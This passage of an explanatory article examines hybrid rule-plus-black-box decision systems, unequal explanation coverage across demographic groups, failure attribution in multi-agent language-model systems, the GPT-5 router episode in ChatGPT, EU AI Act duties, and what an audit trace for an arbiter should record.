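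### When one group gets most of the unexplained decisions

Suppose 200 of the bank's 1,000 customers are under 25. They have paid fewer people before, so rule A covers them less often. The bank makes one decision about each customer:

| Group | Customers | Covered by a rule | Left to the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and over | 800 | 760 (95%) | 40 |
| Under 25 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 200 |

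Transparency is 80 per cent overall, but four out of five young customers get no readable reason. They make up a fifth of the customers but receive four fifths of the unexplained decisions. If the phishing error rates above applied to both groups, the bank would also make the wrong decision for 9.6 per cent of the young customers and 1.2 per cent of the others.

The three COMPAS rules that Ferry and colleagues print have a similar gap. Two apply only to people aged 30 or over and the third only to those aged 24 to 30, so every defendant under 24 goes to the black box.

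Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measured how common such gaps are. They define the coverage gap as the share covered in the best-covered group minus the share in the worst-covered group. For the bank, it is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. They tested four methods of building hybrids on COMPAS, the census data and an employment dataset, and compared groups by age, gender and race. For each method, they trained about 10,000 models on resampled data and kept those with nearly the best accuracy at their level of transparency.

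They found large gaps in coverage between groups in almost every setting. In several cases the gap was close to 1, meaning the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. On COMPAS, models built with Hybrid Rule Sets generally covered African-American defendants less often than the other groups.

The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between 25 and 75 per cent of all cases. This is partly arithmetic. At 80 per cent transparency, the bank's rules could miss every customer under 25, but at 95 per cent they would have to cover at least 150 of the 200.

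Individuals were also treated arbitrarily. Jabbar Zare and colleagues calculated:

arbitrariness = 1 − 2 × |f − ½|

Here f is the share of similarly accurate models in which a rule covers a particular person. Someone covered in 90 per cent of them scores 0.2, and someone covered in half of them scores 1. Scores were highest at medium transparency, so whether some people got a readable decision depended largely on which of many similarly accurate models the developer happened to use.

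The researchers then changed the training method of Ferry and colleagues so that it rejected any set of rules with a coverage gap above 0.05 on the training data. This also greatly reduced the gaps on new data, with little effect on accuracy and only slightly more rules, but it did not make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary. A limit on the gap also needs a minimum for total coverage, which their method has. Otherwise, a developer could close the gap by taking explanations away from the better-covered group.

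Equal coverage does not guarantee equal treatment, because a rule that is often wrong about young customers would raise their coverage while making decisions about them worse. Jabbar Zare and colleagues have not yet tested whether people in the less-covered groups would understand decisions about them better if more of those decisions came from rules.

### Partial transparency or readable models throughout

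Supporters of hybrids see partial transparency as a measurable gain. For a covered case, the rule is the actual cause of the decision, whereas an explanation built afterwards for a black box may be wrong. Ferry and colleagues suggest that reviewers could certify the rules once and have a committee of experts check the black box's decisions. At 80 per cent transparency, the committee would check 200 of every 1,000 decisions.

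Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions with serious consequences, such as those in medicine and criminal justice, should come from models that people can read. In her view, explaining black boxes afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause great harm. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that nobody may use a black box for such a decision without proving that no readable model is similarly accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) also favours readable models, but uses "hybrid" to mean neural networks with symbolic knowledge built in.

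Rudin's rule would still apply to a hybrid, because a hybrid leaves some people's cases to a black box. In Wang and Lin's results, the census hybrid left 28.4 per cent of people to the black box and was 85.0 per cent accurate. An ordinary decision tree with fewer than 30 end points was also 85.0 per cent accurate and left nobody to a black box. The hybrid's two rules are quicker to read than the tree, but they explain fewer of the decisions.

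More recent results are mixed. Heile and colleagues report the accuracy of a single tree and of XGBoost on 17 datasets, and the tree was within two points of XGBoost on 11 of them. On home-equity loans, the tree scored 70.5 per cent and XGBoost 71.2, a difference that could be chance. But the tree was 5.2 points behind on wine quality and 6.6 on another dataset. Rudin herself helped develop these hybrids, which she and her colleagues propose for problems where a single tree isn't accurate enough.

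The two positions therefore overlap. Wang also prefers a fully readable model if it performs as well as a black box, and Rudin's rule permits a black box if nothing readable comes close. But Wang's method starts with a black box that someone has already chosen, while Rudin would make the bank first look for a readable alternative and prove that none exists. That is hard to prove, because a better search might succeed where the first one failed. Someone would also have to decide how much accuracy the bank may give up. If a readable model caught 94 per cent of frauds and the hybrid caught 95, the bank would have to justify leaving a fifth of its customers without a reason in order to catch one more fraud in every hundred.

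## What users, auditors and regulators can see and correct

When a readable model answers a case, people can see the reasons for its answer. Developers who build systems from separate reasoners often promise that people will also be able to find the part that failed, test it by itself, and replace it without changing the rest. Francesca Rossi told IBM that users of SOFAI can "audit decisions, trace which solvers were used and adjust metacognitive parameters", meaning the settings of the arbiter.

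She gave no measurements for her claim, but SOFAI's grid experiments support part of it. The system can log which solver chose each move, and it broke fewer constraints when the arbiter was made more risk-averse. Auditing a decision is harder, because the printed rule for when to call the slow reasoner doesn't match the reported results.

### What separation makes easier

Explicit rules are easier to test than instructions to a language model. Handschuh and colleagues planted one fault in each of several rule sets, programs and prompts of different sizes. Static checks, which analyse rules without running them, found every structural fault, such as a rule that could never apply, at every size. Language models that reviewed code and prompts missed more of these faults as the material grew. A system of three separate neural networks would not have this advantage, because it comes from the rules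 being explicit. Static checks also can't find a rule that is well formed but wrong.

Another argument for separation is that people can update one part at a time. Rossi says that when a company's guidelines change, it only has to update the components that check SOFAI's answers, not the solvers. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, makes the same point about systems of several language models (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*).

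The parts are not fully independent. Replacing the classifier requires a new conversion from scores to error rates, and after a policy change the case library still contains decisions made under the old policy.

### A repair in telephone triage

Handschuh and colleagues provide the best evidence that a trace can help people repair a system. They compared two systems for telephone triage, which decides how urgently a caller needs care. The first is a hybrid like the one in the intake interviews described earlier. A separate language model, the judge, decides whether the caller has answered each question. In the second system, one language model conducts the whole call.

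With 14 simulated callers, the model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs and the hybrid in only 243. Handschuh and colleagues then read the judge's recorded verdicts and reasons. They found that all 37 of the hybrid's errors had the same cause, and corrected it in one place, the judge. Afterwards the hybrid was right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers. It also cost less per call than the model alone.

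Their design advice shows one way a judge can go wrong. Suppose the system asks a caller whether she has chest pain, and she says no. She has answered the question, but a judge that must say "yes" or "no" to whether she answered might say "no" because she has no pain. They therefore recommend the labels "answered" and "not answered". If the judge also records a reason, a reviewer can see when the verdict contradicts that reason.

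The repair shows that a trace can lead developers to a fault, but it is weaker evidence that separate components make a system better. The trace helped to find a fault in the judge, a component that only the hybrid needed. After the repair, the accuracy of the hybrid and the model alone differed by only four runs in 280, which could easily be chance, and the runs came from only 14 callers. The people who found the fault had also built the system. An outside auditor might have taken much longer, or might not have had access to the verdicts.

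It also helped that all 37 errors had the same cause. If they had come from many different combinations of question, answer and verdict, no single correction would have removed them.

### When every part passes its test

A system can get worse although none of its reasoners has changed. In an invented example, the bank tests its classifier and its case library on the same 1,000 transfers:

| Payee | Transfers | Classifier right | Case library right |
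|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 900 | 882 | 810 |
| New | 100 | 60 | 90 |

The arbiter uses the classifier for known payees and the library for new ones, so the system gets 882 + 90 = 972 transfers right. Then a fault in the arbiter sends everything to the classifier, and the number falls to 942 because errors on new payees rise from 10 to 40. If the bank tests each reasoner separately again, both get the same results as before. To notice the fault, someone has to test the whole system or check how often the arbiter uses each reasoner.

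How thoroughly people can test the arbiter depends on its design. If it follows a fixed order, and each of three reasoners can return "release", return "hold", give no answer or fail, there are 4³ = 64 combinations, and a tester can check them all. If it instead compares two scores from 0.00 to 1.00, each given to two decimal places, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs. A program can run through these too, but someone would have to decide the right outcome for each. If the arbiter has learned to choose based on the details of a transfer, testers have no complete list of inputs to check.

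Testing all 64 combinations doesn't show how often each one occurs. If the classifier and the library tend to miss the same frauds, the arbiter can follow its policy perfectly and still release them.

Problems between components are common in systems of several language models. *MAST*, a catalogue of 14 kinds of failure, draws on more than 1,600 records of such systems. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the catalogue shows that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as mistakes by individual models.

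### Finding the component that caused a failure

When such a system fails, someone has to work out which component was responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well people and language models can do this from logs. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The agents were mostly language models with tools such as a web browser, so the results may not apply to a system that includes a rule engine whose derivations people can check.

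They called an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Written as a formula, for an error by agent i at step t:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if the original run fails and the run with this error corrected succeeds, otherwise 0

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the 184 failures, or just under half an hour per failure. Each was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and they settled these cases by discussion.

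The researchers then gave the logs to the language model GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or read one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly decided which half of the log contained the error. The table shows averages over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the original task:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
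| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Halving the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as 53.5 per cent accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2 per cent in finding the step, but these figures come from two different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent was worse than chance at finding the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

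The methods were more useful for finding which agent failed most often. In one system with several fixed roles, all three methods picked the web-browsing agent, as the experts had. A developer could use this result to decide which component to improve first, even though the model was often wrong about individual failures. The result is less useful to a customer who complains about a held transfer and needs an answer about that transfer.

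### Better models, better logs

Results have improved a lot since then. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave recent models logs from the same benchmark. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) presents a better way to choose what the model reads. The method works backwards from the final result, following handovers between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that appear in several steps. The model sees these steps in detail and the rest only as an overview.

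Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, used no language model for the search. They trained a simple ranking model on labelled failures to pick out the faulty step from its wording. The table gives the main results:

| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, long logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
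| CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, all logs | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA, 156 steps on average | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| RecordRoute | planted errors | not comparable | 90.9% |
| RecordRoute | natural errors | not tested | 27.1% |

The first three rows are not directly comparable with the 2025 averages. CoLFA, for example, received the correct answer to the original task, while half of the earlier tests withheld it. Still, methods have gone from finding the exact step little more often than chance to finding it in about half of the short logs. On LongRCA's long logs, where CoLFA didn't receive the answers, it got the step wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

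The gap between the last two rows matters to anyone who tests an audit tool by planting errors, because a tool that finds nine out of ten planted errors may find only about one in four natural ones. Part of the gap comes from log length, since the logs with planted errors averaged about six records and those with natural errors had about 27 steps. RecordRoute also had far fewer natural failures to learn from (218) than planted ones (6,257).

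Zheng and colleagues found that a model can contain more information about a failure than its answer shows. The small model Qwen 7B named the right step in 12.7 per cent of the short logs. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations found it in 47.6 per cent. An auditor can use this method only with access to the model's internals and a set of labelled failures, which the owner of a commercial model may not provide.

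Many logs also lack the information needed to find the cause of a failure. The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers can't reliably find the cause of at least 21 per cent of these failures from the outputs alone. They collected 220 new failures with full records and tested the same method on full and partial versions. With the full records, it identified the right component in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Rerunning the system from the suspected step raised the figure for steps from 30 to 33 per cent, a smaller gain than the inputs and description provided.

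### When reviewers disagree about the cause

Even a complete log doesn't settle which component to blame. Suppose the router sends a fraudulent transfer to the classifier, which gives it a fraud score of 0.10, and the bank releases it. The case library would have recognised the fraud. Correcting either the router's choice or the classifier's score would have prevented the loss. Under the rule used by Zhang and colleagues, the router is responsible because it acted first.

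If the bank instead runs both reasoners before the arbiter picks the classifier's answer, the same rule makes the classifier responsible, because its error now comes first. Chen and colleagues, however, blame a later component if it had the job of catching the error and missed it. Under their rule, the arbiter would be responsible if its job included checking the answers. The bank therefore needs to write down, before anything goes wrong, what its arbiter is supposed to catch.

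*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 logs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, one expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts that it began by writing code. The paper concludes that models have seemed worse at finding faulty steps than they are, because benchmarks accept only one answer.

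This probably explains part of the low scores. But Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well before any discussion, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It would be sensible for auditors to ask several reviewers for a step and a reason, and to start with the steps they all marked.

### The ChatGPT router

Millions of people experienced a faulty arbiter in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of language models with a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI had described the models and the router in its documentation, but according to Goldman, many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

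For part of a day, GPT-5's router didn't work, and requests that needed the reasoning model didn't reach it. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". By his account, the fault was in the switching between models, so testing each model separately would not have revealed it.

Users could see that the answers were bad, but not which model had produced them. Even Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman he could not confirm his belief that the router sometimes sent parts of one request to different models. The technology site The Decoder reported that some users suspected OpenAI of sending expensive requests to cheaper models to save money.

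OpenAI then changed the interface so that hovering over the "Regenerate" button showed which model had answered. This helps users who want to ask again with a stronger model, but it doesn't settle the suspicion about costs, because it doesn't show why the system chose that model.

The router greatly increased the use of reasoning models. Altman said that their use rose from under 1 to 7 per cent among free users and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. These figures don't measure how often the router chose well.

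On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. In the release note, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI said it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning". These users now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected a reasoning model themselves. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that those models cost OpenAI more to run.

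The router had also sent messages showing signs of psychological distress to models designed for such situations, and Free and Go users lost this feature too. OpenAI justified the change by pointing out that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. A better default model does reduce the need to switch, but a benchmark of one model doesn't measure what the old router and specialised models together did for people in distress. To find out what the rollback changed, OpenAI would have to compare the complete old and new systems on the same conversations.

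### How ChatGPT selects models in late 2026

OpenAI has since given users more control over the choice. The Decoder reported that by the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had moved automatic switching into a settings menu. With GPT-5.5, users could turn it on or off. OpenAI warned that when the fast model passed a request on, ChatGPT might show no sign of reasoning if the reasoning was brief, so the lack of a display doesn't prove that the fast model answered.

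With GPT-6, users on paid plans choose a level of effort, from Instant to Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the model behind each level. GPT-6 Sol runs the levels from Instant to Extra High, and Pro uses a stronger model. Free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna, and can press "Think" to have the same model reason about a harder question.

In one undated version of its help page, OpenAI writes that Instant no longer switches to a higher level for complex requests on the Plus and Pro plans, even if the user asks it to "think harder". ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety. These users now choose the level of effort themselves, except when the arbiter switches for safety. Those switches are harder for users to check because they depend on a judgement about the user that the user may never see.

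Two people with the same settings may also be using different models. OpenAI (2026) told Plus and Pro subscribers in its October 2026 release notes that some of them might see GPT-6.1 Terra in the default presets for its Work feature, while others saw GPT-6.1 Sol. Two colleagues comparing answers to find out whether ChatGPT has become worse need to check the model name first.

### What the EU AI Act requires

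The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed rules for high-risk systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list includes emergency triage of patients, so a triage line like the one above would probably fall under these rules if a health service used it for emergencies. The bank's screening system probably would not, because the list covers AI that assesses creditworthiness but exempts AI used to detect financial fraud.

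The Act contains no separate rules for arbiters. Its duties apply to the whole system, and therefore to the component that chooses between reasoners:

| Provision | Duty | Consequence for the arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11, Annex IV | Document the design choices and how the software components work together | The provider has to describe it |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Log events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Choices that could create a risk belong in the log |
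| Article 14 | Enable people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | The people in charge need to be able to override a bad choice |
| Article 86 | Explain the system's role in a decision, and the main elements of the decision, to people it significantly affects | The explanation may have to mention the arbiter if its choice was decisive |

The last column is an interpretation. Article 12 states what the logs of high-risk systems are for, but it lists required fields only for remote biometric identification. A provider could therefore log every final decision of a triage line and argue that this is enough, while an auditor might insist on the judge's verdicts as well. Article 86 doesn't expressly entitle anyone to know which reasoner produced a result.

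An arbiter with hand-written rules is probably not exempt either. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, but a hybrid system also contains a trained model.

In the version adopted in 2024, these duties apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A provider should check the current consolidated text of the Act before relying on either date.

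Under the EU AI Act, an ordinary chatbot is generally not a high-risk system. Article 50 requires its provider to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, but not to tell them which model answered or why a router picked it. So OpenAI probably chose to show ChatGPT users much of what they can now see about routing, and it could reverse that decision.

### What a sufficient trace would record

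A trace is sufficient if a reviewer can use it to repeat the arbiter's choice and find out what would have changed it. The records that Chen and colleagues collected are a good starting point. They include the task, the system's design and configuration, the complete input and output of each step, and any calls to outside tools. Handschuh and colleagues store each answer from a language model with its date, the model's name, the messages the model received and whether the call succeeded.

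For a system with an arbiter, the trace also needs the arbiter's own inputs, its policy and its choice. The table shows what the bank might record for the customer's transfer, with invented details:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions in use | rules 14, classifier 6, case library of 3 March, arbiter policy 9 |
| Input to each component | 4,200 euros, new payee, password unchanged |
| Rule engine | ran, no rule applied |
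| Classifier | ran, fraud score 0.72 |
| Case library | ran, closest case legitimate, similarity 0.81 |
| Changes to these results before the arbiter received them | none |
| Arbiter's policy | if no rule applies, hold when the fraud score is 0.50 or higher |
| Decision and source | hold, decided by the classifier |
| Human action | an analyst phoned the customer and released the money after 40 minutes |
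| Later outcome | the customer confirmed the payment, no fraud reported |

A reviewer can apply the policy to the recorded score and get the same result. The reviewer can also change the score to 0.40 and see that the bank would have released the money. The similarity score has no effect under this policy.

The entry for changed results is meant to expose a silent rule override. "No rule applied", "the call failed" and "the reply was unreadable" need separate entries because each requires a different fix.

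If the arbiter is a trained model, the bank has to keep the arbiter's exact version and complete input so that a reviewer can repeat the choice. Rerunning the system with stored answers from a language model shows how the system used those answers, but not whether the language model would give them again.

The bank could regularly run every reasoner on a random sample of transfers and store the answers without acting on them, to find out whether reasoners that never ran would have done better. If it did this for 200 of its 20,000 daily transfers, it could notice within days that the arbiter had stopped using the library for new payees, and estimate how many errors this had caused.

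Detailed traces contain personal data, which the bank may have to delete. Handschuh and colleagues' software can remove every stored model answer that contains a deleted text, so that repeating a run can't bring the text back. But removing these answers can also destroy the evidence for a complaint, so the bank has to decide how long to keep full traces and who may read them. The customer needs to know that the classifier's score led to the hold and how to challenge the hold. The analyst needs the rest of the table, and an auditor needs many such tables, together with every version of the arbiter's policy.
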